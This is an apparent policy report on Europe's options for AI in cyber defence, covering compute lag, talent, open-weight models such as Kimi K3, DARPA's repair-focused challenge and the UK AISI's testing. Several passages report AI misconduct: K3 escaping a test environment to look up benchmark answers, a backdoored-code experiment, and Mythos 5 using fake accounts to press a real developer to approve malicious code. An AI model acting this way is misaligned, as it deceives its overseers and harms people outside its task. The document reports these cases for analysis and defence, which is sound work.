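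The European projects can be compared with two other clusters by number of processors instead of by money. One is a cluster of 100,000 processors, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the working size at the frontier in 2026. The other is Colossus 2, an American cluster of about 550,000.

| Developer | Processors | Months behind 100,000 | Months behind 550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA (estimate) | 1,350 | 23 | 31 |
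| Mistral, for Large 4 | 3,800 | 17 | 26 |
| EFAI | 11,400 | 11 | 20 |
| One gigafactory | 100,000 | 0 | 9 |

The table assumes that all processors are equally good and that each developer uses its whole cluster on one model for the same length of time. The equal training time is unfair to EUROPA, which has its processors for a year, whereas a company might train a model in four months. Allowing for this cuts EUROPA's lag behind the smaller cluster from 23 months to about 17. But a team that trains for a year finishes with methods it chose a year earlier.

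If the leaders' costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a European project with a fixed budget will also fall another six and a half months behind each year. EFAI's pledges run for five years at a constant rate. On that budget, a laboratory that started 11 months behind would be more than three years behind by the fifth year, unless it found a better method or more money.

A model that is a year behind the best models can still be useful. If finished in late 2027, it would be about as good as the leading models of late 2026, which break into reasonably well-secured test networks. But Europeans can already download something better. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. A European developer would need nearly a third of the leaders' budget to train a model six months behind theirs. At the costs projected for late 2027,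 that means roughly $300 million to $1 billion for a single model, and several times as much for its successor a year later. Of the European plans, only a gigafactory provides enough computing power for that.

Most of what the formula leaves out would lengthen the lag. It assumes that the newcomer knows everything the leaders know, but they keep many of their methods and much of their data secret. It also counts only one successful training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work rather than final training runs. A newcomer would probably need more failed experiments to reach the same result. After training, the owner has to pay to run the model, which can cost more than training it if many people use it.

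Copying, by contrast, lowers the budget a developer needs. A developer can learn from published research and train its model on a stronger model's answers, although the American companies' terms forbid customers from using answers this way to build a competitor. Under the formula, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to between a quarter and half of the leaders' budget. If the Chinese developers spent less than that, they had help from copying.

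### The people who know how

Woodward and Rogoyski say research staff account for between a quarter and half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and they think money alone cannot buy the leading laboratories' know-how. Researchers need experience to make many of the decisions in a long training run, such as whether to stop and go back when the model suddenly gets worse, or whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a hundred times the size.

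Author lists suggest how many people it takes to build a frontier model. Meta credited more than 500 people with its Llama 3 models in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek credited about 200 with its V3 model the same year. Far fewer people have planned a large training run from beginning to end, but Europe has some of them. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and from Meta's research laboratory in Paris.

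The best AI researchers are extremely expensive. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior people received offers of that kind. Even without such offers, paying 200 researchers €1 million a year each would cost EFAI €200 million a year, more than the €160 million a year its private partners have pledged. EFAI will have to rely partly on people who accept lower pay so that they can publish freely or live in Europe. The AI Office, a public employer, has had trouble filling posts because it cannot adjust its pay.

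Migration has become more favourable to Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. But people who stay away from America do not necessarily come to Europe, and the figures don't cover the experts already working in California. An expert quoted by the German broadcaster DW thinks Europe's AI companies also need the state as an "anchor customer", one whose regular orders let them grow. Those orders will also matter to researchers choosing an employer, because they make it more likely that the company will build another model.

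Europe also spreads its experts thinly. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) reports that 59 founders and scientists warned Brussels in late 2026 that Europe was losing the AI race. One of them, Piotr Sankowski, blames national silos. By the lag formula, splitting a budget equally among 35 projects would put each more than 18 months further behind than a single joint project. Some of the 35 exist mainly to serve a national language, which does not require a frontier model and can be done by adapting an existing model for a few million dollars.

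### Build now, prepare to build or stay out

Christian Cyron of the Helmholtz Centre Hereon and Jenia Jitsev of the Jülich research centre, in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open, frontier models*, give four reasons for Europe to start building. First, developers of open-weight models can choose not to publish their next one, and nobody has shown that an old model can be adapted to match its successor. Second, a model's weights reveal little about the data and methods that shaped its behaviour, so outsiders cannot fully assess its risks. Third, builders decide what the technology becomes and who gets it first. Fourth, public researchers cannot study how such models are made unless they can see the whole process.

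Training a model in Europe would protect access during a long interruption but do little in a short one like that of June. If foreign developers stopped publishing weights, Europeans would keep those they had already downloaded. If the best of these trailed the frontier by six months at that point, a European model with a lag of 17 months would be no improvement for the first 11 months. The arguments about understanding are stronger than the one about access, and they do not require a model that matches the leaders. People who have trained a fairly large model know what to ask a company about its data, failed runs and safety tests, which would help the AI Office as well as researchers. Cyron and Jitsev do not estimate what any of this would cost.

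Guy Ward-Jackson and Keegan McBride propose that Europe keep the ability to build a model quickly without building a frontier model now. They call this "AI latency", after countries such as Japan that have no nuclear weapons but have the industry and materials to make them fairly fast. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would take $300 billion and ten years. Under their plan, a group of willing countries, each with its own national centre of expertise, would do five things:

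- run a permanent programme that adapts leading open-weight models and trains smaller ones from them
- share data and computers on European soil
- train people for every stage of building a model
- practise switching government services from one supplier's model to another's
- agree in advance what kind of disruption would make them build a full-scale model together

The proposal came out in May, a month before the American order. Its examples of a trigger for the project included sudden export restrictions, so the order would have been a natural test. But the order lasted 18 days, and training a large model takes months, so a project launched on 12 June would hardly have begun when Lutnick withdrew the controls. A sensible trigger would have to account for how long the interruption lasts. Stored weights make the plan more practical, because they would keep a European service useful for much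 of a year while a joint team trained a replacement.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading in one respect, because plutonium keeps for decades while AI skills and processors become outdated within a few years. A government could not buy 100,000 processors after the crisis had started, particularly if the government that cut off the models also controlled the chips. A country with latency therefore needs a large cluster already in use and a team that has recently trained a model on it. The plan is cheaper than competing at the frontier, but still costs billions. Ward-Jackson and McBride point out that the computers and engineers would do useful work in the meantime. The proposal may also have some deterrent value, since a supplier has less reason to cut off a customer who can replace the product.

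Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries with little or no AI capability not to attempt frontier training, because it would take money from measures that do more for security. Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars would buy a national service running existing models, and tens of millions a year would pay for independent testing and trained staff. They think no country outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to an independent frontier model. But they also recommend that neighbouring countries pool capability, and the EU as a whole has Mistral, public supercomputers and a large market. Their advice is sound for Latvia or Portugal but leaves open what the EU's 27 countries should do together.

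In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that Europe should stop competing to build the most powerful model and concentrate on putting useful ones to work. He was responding to *Europe 2031*, a widely discussed scenario from June 2026 in which the EU nearly falls apart because it failed to invest in AI. Caudron argues that no superpower could use its AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order it depends on. That may be true of the most extreme uses, but the June order was a much smaller step and did not bring down the world order.

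The positions are closer than their language suggests. No side shows how Europe could soon match the American leaders, and all sides want Europe to have people who can adapt and run capable models. They disagree about whether to pay for large training runs before a crisis. There is a good case for paying for some, because skills fade without practice and stored models eventually become outdated. The case for spending the Commission's hundreds of billions depends on a long loss of both American models and new open-weight ones. If that happened, a model 17 months behind would be far better than nothing, but until then European taxpayers would be paying for a worse model than the one they could download.

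EUROPA makes most sense as practice of this kind. Governments would get more from it if the consortium published how it trained the model and kept its team together afterwards, but the award pays for one year of computing. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports an EU envoy's view of how much time is left, and EUROPA's computing alone will take most of that time.

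### Would a narrow cyber model be cheaper?

A government that mainly wants to find and fix flaws might train a model for that alone. PISM recommends specialised models built on high-quality data as a realistic alternative for the EU, while Cyron and Jitsev consider them insufficient for technological sovereignty.

Training a narrow model from scratch would save less than one might expect, because finding serious flaws takes general abilities. A model has to read manuals, follow a programmer's reasoning across thousands of lines of code and work out what an unfamiliar system is supposed to do. A model trained only on code and exploits would probably lack many of these abilities. Specialising an existing general model is much cheaper because its general training has already been paid for. Mistral is doing this with Large 4, and others can do it with downloaded weights.

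Building a good system around a model can be cheaper still. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which competing systems had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws the organisers had not planted. The systems combined older automated testing tools with general language models, mostly from American companies, and no team had to train a frontier model.

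The Commission plans something similar, a Grand Challenge for AI that helps security teams repair flaws, due to launch in the last quarter of 2026. Repair is a good problem to choose, since ENISA considers it a bigger bottleneck than discovery. A tool that tests patches and works out which machines need them first would also stay useful when a better model came along. But if the winning tool worked only with an American company's model, another order like the one in June would disable it. The Commission could guard against this by requiring each entrant to repeat part of the competition with a model running on a European computer.

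## Open-weight models on European computers: the case of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, so a European government can run it without anyone's permission. British and American testers found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became downloadable in early November and did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in British tests published on 8 December. A model this capable is good enough for most defensive work. European defenders will have more trouble repairing flaws than finding them.

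### The joint assessment of July 2026

Moonshot offered K3 through its own service from 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and published the results on 23 July as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

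One of their tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model receives the flaw and only has to exploit it. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own choosing, which gives an attacker control of the target. K3 scored 32 per cent, and the best earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 24 per cent. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never reached the final stage, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

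The testers also let K3 attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to one part of the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski say only closed models had done this before, and the two best had succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts.

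AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' scores show their full capability rather than what an ordinary customer gets. K3's safeguards stayed on but did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A European security team that can buy an American model only with its safeguards on may therefore get more help from K3, even though K3 is weaker.

The network was an easy target because it had a planted route for the attacker and no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. K3's result on exploits comes from one set of flaws in one program, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what the testers could run.

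### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It had trained K3 much further but removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent and the original K3 33.3 per cent.

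The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But K3.1 Pro is still far better at exploiting flaws than K3, probably because it is far better at programming. Attackers could also use the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which by Moonshot's count solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks.

AISI then tested K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. It gave the two models the same hacking tools and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. It disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot sells it. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives these results:

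| Simulated network | Task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Start inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine and complete 23 steps | 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 | 2 of 10 attempts; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Start outside, without passwords, from one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts; best attempt reached step 21 |
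| Zero Energy | Break into a well-secured network with no planted route | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

With so few attempts, a difference of one success means little. AISI did not test the models on developing exploits, K3's main weakness in July, and nobody was defending the networks. Still, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

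Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro just under five months later, on 4 November. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 on 10 September. That access gave ENISA a lead of about eight weeks over people who download models, at least in attacking networks like these.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, did break into Zero Energy. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model that can do the same should appear between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects today's best closed capabilities to reach open models in 2027.

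### What it takes to run such a model

Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely connected AI processors. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, while a recent AI processor has roughly 0.1 to 0.3 terabytes of memory. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, up to a million tokens at a time.

Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a very large cluster works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per processor. At that price, 64 processors would cost $2 million to $3 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more. The 64 processors would draw about 100 kilowatts, a fiftieth of what Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses. At €120 to €180 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost around €100,000 to €160,000. Staff would cost much more than electricity. A team of ten at €120,000 each comes to €1.2 million a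 year, and keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees.

One installation of this size might serve a single agency. A country that wants to offer the service to its ministries, hospitals and power companies needs several, preferably at different sites. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for countries that start with little:

| What a country would pay for | Approximate cost |
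|---|---|
| Running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or special field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Independent testing and training of staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Smaller open models cut the cost further. AISI's July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the cost of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but a defender with thousands of programs to check may prefer to scan them with a cheap model first and then use a stronger one on whatever it flags.

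Owners need their own test networks to find out what each new model can do and where it fails. They also have to contain these models. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers on the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend narrow login rights, separate networks, permissions that the owner can withdraw, and enough monitoring to notice a runaway process.

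Many organisations will rent a model from a cloud company instead of buying processors. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, K3's licence imposes commercial obligations on companies that sell the model as a service. These obligations affect a European cloud provider more than a ministry that runs K3 for itself. A host can also withdraw the model, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights locally, own enough computing power to run them and practise switching over from the American service. A government that has only downloaded the weights would have to look for processors during a crisis.

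### What the surrounding software adds

Language models often report flaws that do not exist, so the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge required mechanical proof of each suspected flaw.

Each system received the source code of a real open-source program and a small program that fed data into the part under test. To find flaws, it ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, while language models read the code, picked out risky functions and wrote inputs that would reach them. The two methods complement each other because a fuzzer can try millions of variations with little computing power but seldom guesses the complicated file format a program expects, whereas a language model can often write a valid file at the first attempt.

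To confirm a flaw, the system ran the input on a version of the program with built-in checks, called sanitizers. These stop the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as reading memory outside the area reserved for it. An input that set off a sanitizer proved that the flaw was real, and anyone could repeat the test. The better systems also grouped inputs that triggered the same flaw, so that one flaw did not produce many reports.

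To write the patch, a language model received the crash report and the surrounding code and proposed a change. The system rebuilt the program, checked that the input that had caused the crash no longer did so, and ran the program's ordinary tests to see whether everything else still worked. If a test failed, the model received the error message and tried again.

In the final, the systems patched about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. They also wrote 11 patches for flaws already in the original software. To encourage repair, DARPA awarded up to three times as many points for a working patch as for finding a flaw.

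These systems used language models from mid-2025 or earlier. The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, relied on cheaper models that lacked the extended reasoning of the best ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that open model as equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at hacking. A European agency can therefore already download a better model than the finalists had. It can also download much of the finalists' software, because DARPA required the teams to publish it.

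But the competition concentrated on flaws that a machine can recognise. If a hospital's website shows one patient another patient's records, nothing crashes and no sanitizer reports an error. To spot the flaw, somebody has to know who is allowed to see which records. The quality of the model matters more for such flaws, and so do people who know the system.

### Repair is scarcer than discovery

DARPA's systems finished their work when a patch passed its tests. Outside a competition, a maintainer still has to accept and publish the patch, and every user has to install it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent of the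 total were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since the ledger can lag behind the maintainers' work and some reports were recent, but even if it were five times as high, about four out of five flaws would still be open.

Bad reports also take up maintainers' time. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish developer who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced that the project would stop paying for reported flaws because it was receiving so many worthless AI-written reports. Maintainers can check a report much faster when it includes an input that crashes the program and a tested patch.

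Suppose a team can fix 50 flaws a month and already receives 100 reports. A model that raised that to 200 reports would not help the team fix more flaws. A model that showed which 50 were most dangerous would help, and one that wrote patches good enough to double the team's output would help more. An open-weight model could do much of this work, because the defender already has the source code, the report and time to try again.

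The Commission plans its Grand Challenge on AI-assisted repair for this reason. It should copy DARPA's emphasis on patches but judge entrants by how their patches fare after submission. It could measure how many patches maintainers accept, how long they spend checking each one, and how many patches later cause a fault. It could also include old industrial equipment that owners can rarely switch off, because a patch that takes an hour to write may take six months to install.

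According to the European Commission, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full by the end of 2027, requires manufacturers to deal with flaws throughout a product's life. Many of those products contain open-source code that volunteers maintain. When a manufacturer sends them an AI-written patch, one of them still has to review it, so European governments could speed up repairs by paying maintainers for that time.

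### Whether a slightly older model is good enough

Woodward and Rogoyski think that much defensive work does not need a frontier model. They mention sorting logs, writing rules that detect attacks, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code. The European Commission also says that AI already available, including open-source models, can strengthen the EU's cyber defences.

The essay *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* warns against treating a lag of a few months as harmless. A company that uses AI to summarise contracts loses little by using a model that is a few months old, but a security team faces attackers who may have the newer model and need to find only one way in.

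A country that relies on finding every flaw before its enemies do needs the best model it can get, because a small difference in quality can greatly change its chances. Suppose the attacker's model can find *n* flaws in a system, and the defender's model finds each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others. The defender then finds all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. With 20 flaws, that is 12 per cent if *p* is 0.9 and 82 per cent if *p* is 0.99.

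Sensible defenders do not rely on that alone. A single flaw rarely gives an attacker everything. An intruder in The Last Ones has to complete 32 steps, and a real security team can interrupt any of them. In March, the NCSC found that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. An open-weight model reading network logs overnight could catch an intruder using a stronger model. Separate networks and well-protected passwords also help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

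In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face by obtaining login details and finding a previously unknown flaw. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face fended them off with the help of open-weight models, though it took considerable effort. The open-weight models were weaker than OpenAI's, but they helped limit the break-in.

How much the lag matters also depends on who is attacking. Criminals can download K3.1 Pro as easily as a European agency can, but the agency has its own source code and network plans and can search for months without hiding. The Chinese and American intelligence services may have unpublished models. Against them, a downloaded model gives Europe what Woodward and Rogoyski call "a floor, not parity". European authorities should therefore keep seeking access to models like Mythos for software that whole countries depend on, and run open models for routine work.

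*EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* proposes to secure that access by building so many data centres in Europe that American AI companies come to rely on them. An American cutoff would then also hurt American customers. But an order like the one in June bars foreigners from using a model without restricting the use of data centres, so the companies could keep serving their American customers from Europe. The plan therefore gives Europe leverage only if its governments are willing to retaliate by stopping that service. In the meantime, the same data centres could run open models.

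### Risks of a Chinese model

Running K3 on a disconnected European computer keeps the data away from Moonshot, whereas using Moonshot's own service gives the data to a company that Chinese law obliges to assist the country's intelligence services. A government should therefore treat the service and the downloaded model differently. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the same distinction and point out that an American start-up association proposed it to the US government in July.

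Kimi K3's weights could still contain hidden behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when it said 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. Someone could in principle train a model to overlook certain flaws in European software, and inspecting its weights would probably not reveal this. No public evidence shows that Moonshot has done so.

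Models can also produce harmful output without anyone intending it. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote seriously flawed code in 19 per cent of cases. The share rose to 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of the model's political training than sabotage.

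Automated checks protect a defender from some of this. If K3.1 Pro reports a flaw, the defender can confirm it by running an input that crashes the program, regardless of who trained the model. But a sanitizer cannot reveal a flaw that the model leaves out of its report, so important code still needs a second search by a model from another country, such as Mistral Large 4. Tests can also miss a weakness that a patch introduces, so a person should review patches for the most sensitive systems.

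The US government could also restrict European access to K3. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin, and the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and other companies objected in a joint statement, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski fear that the same American decisions could affect both the American service Europeans use and their Chinese fallback. If American cloud companies had to remove K3, a European bank that rented it from one of them would lose access. A bank running its own copy on its own processors could keep using K3, but its lawyers might advise against doing so if the bank also did business in the United States.

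### If new weights stop coming

China could restrict its companies' future models too, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. According to The Decoder, American officials allege that Moonshot trained K3 partly on the answers of American models. If American companies manage to prevent such training, later Chinese models may be weaker or take longer to appear.

Europe would keep its stored weights, and the history of K3.1 Pro suggests that they could be improved. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot started from the same base as K3 and made most of the changes in later training. The model practised on tasks from hundreds of fields and learned from the results. On Moonshot's own test, this raised the share of real flaws it could exploit from 33.3 to 81 per cent in about three months. A European team could try something similar with K3's weights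 without training a model from scratch.

This stage would probably cost much more than the single-digit millions that Woodward and Rogoyski allow for adapting a model. Moonshot used far more computing power for this stage than it had for K3 and has not published the cost. The team would also need thousands of practice tasks that a computer can mark. Cyber defence has an advantage because a program can check whether an exploit works or a patch stops a crash. The tasks from DARPA's competition would be a start, and a European Grand Challenge could produce many more if the Commission required the organisers to publish them.

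## The UK AI Security Institute: testing before release by agreement

Britain has no frontier developer and no law that requires developers to submit models for testing. Even so, American companies have agreed to let its AI Security Institute (AISI) test several of the strongest American models before release. AISI published an assessment of Mythos Preview six days after the launch, when no EU authority had used the model. But in September 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from AISI for the first time, and the White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to make the institute wait until American agencies had finished their tests.

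### What the developers have agreed to

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023. At the Bletchley Park AI summit that month, leading developers and a group of governments agreed in principle that states should help test models before release. In April 2024, POLITICO reported that most of the developers had still not given AISI a model before release. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

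The public part of the arrangement is a few short memoranda. The government signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI in July. The memoranda state an intention to share information about capabilities and risks, but they are not legally binding and do not guarantee AISI access to any particular model. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The working terms are secret, so outsiders do not know how many days of testing a company must allow, when it must supply a version without safeguards, or whether it can object to what AISI publishes.

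In return, developers get help from AISI's specialists, who look for weaknesses that criminals might otherwise find first and can draw on the NCSC's knowledge. An outside test also makes a company's safety claims more believable. The risk to the company is small because AISI normally uses a model over a remote connection and the weights stay with the developer.

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but Parliament has not passed any. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI would need legislation to compel a company to share a model. AISI has not asked for such powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements and wants to develop technical practices with industry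 that could later become formal standards.

Its closest foreign partner is the American testing body CAISI. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together and exchange staff, and the institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026. In October AISI called CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently its new name.

### Money, staff and pay

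AISI is a directorate of the British science ministry. The £100 million usually quoted as its funding was the initial sum given to its predecessor, a taskforce set up earlier in 2023. AISI has since put its budget at about £66 million a year. It also has priority use of public supercomputers. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

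The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates. Its job advertisements have offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the middle of that range, 100 specialists would cost about £10.5 million before pensions and taxes, less than a sixth of the budget. The rest has to cover computing, contractors, research grants and other staff. Private companies pay far more, but AISI has still recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At the institute, they can work on unreleased models from several competing companies, which no single developer can offer.

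AISI also covers chemical and biological misuse and how AI persuades people. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Many of these were already public.

### The tests of Mythos Preview

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a tester hides a piece of text in a vulnerable system and the attacker proves success by retrieving it. AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any at the expert level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved expert-level challenges 73 per cent of the time, with five runs and up to 50 million tokens per run.

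Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to get from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

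Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. The average number of steps is better evidence because it includes failed attempts. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit, so a patient attacker with more money would probably do better.

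Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computers that an attacker has to get through first, so the failure does not show that it would be bad at attacking the industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test networks had no defenders and lacked common security tools. AISI advised organisations to install updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep full logs. It also recommended Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme that covers such basic protections.

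AISI confirmed in its evaluation that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models. But it tested the model on exercises with known solutions, so it did not check Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software.

### Newer models and harder networks

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI took this as a sign that progress was not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks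 among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

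AISI consulted the NCSC when it built its harder networks, including Zero Energy, the well-secured one that two OpenAI models have now solved. In April, AISI could not say whether a model could attack a well-defended system; less than eight months later, it had a partial answer. It still has no published result for the case that banks and ministries most need to know about, a network with a security team that detects and responds to intruders.

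### The August incident

To measure what a model can do, AISI has to remove the safeguards that keep it from attacking. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that during such testing, in a small number of runs, models had used their internet access to act against real systems and people outside the test. AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing test network with a new one, and had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it.

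Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). OpenAI's models were also involved, and OpenAI stressed that they were running with fewer safeguards than its ordinary products.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) describes three changes the institute made with help from the NCSC. The institute now controls internet access more tightly, monitors tests while they run, and has reassessed how it designs the tests and their surroundings. It could then resume most of its work.

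A government that wants early access to such models should expect similar difficulties. A single attack on Zero Energy can last more than 40 hours, so a person or a reliable automatic system has to watch the model day and night. A new institute would also have less experience than AISI, which had been running cyber tests for almost three years when this happened.

### What early access has changed

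The best evidence concerns safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that AISI and CAISI had found in its products and the repairs it had made. OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic said the testers' findings had led it to restructure one of its defences. Companies like to appear cooperative, but these two had little reason to invent flaws in their own products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the science ministry's annual report for 2025–26, which credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release.

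Advice to defenders is also easy to document, but its effect is not. After GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin reports. No published figures show how many did. The advice that came with the Mythos Preview results, such as installing updates, was sound but had been standard for years. The NCSC had also warned defenders in March 2026, based on models anyone could buy. Early access mainly made the warning more urgent and meant it came before most organisations could see the new model for themselves.

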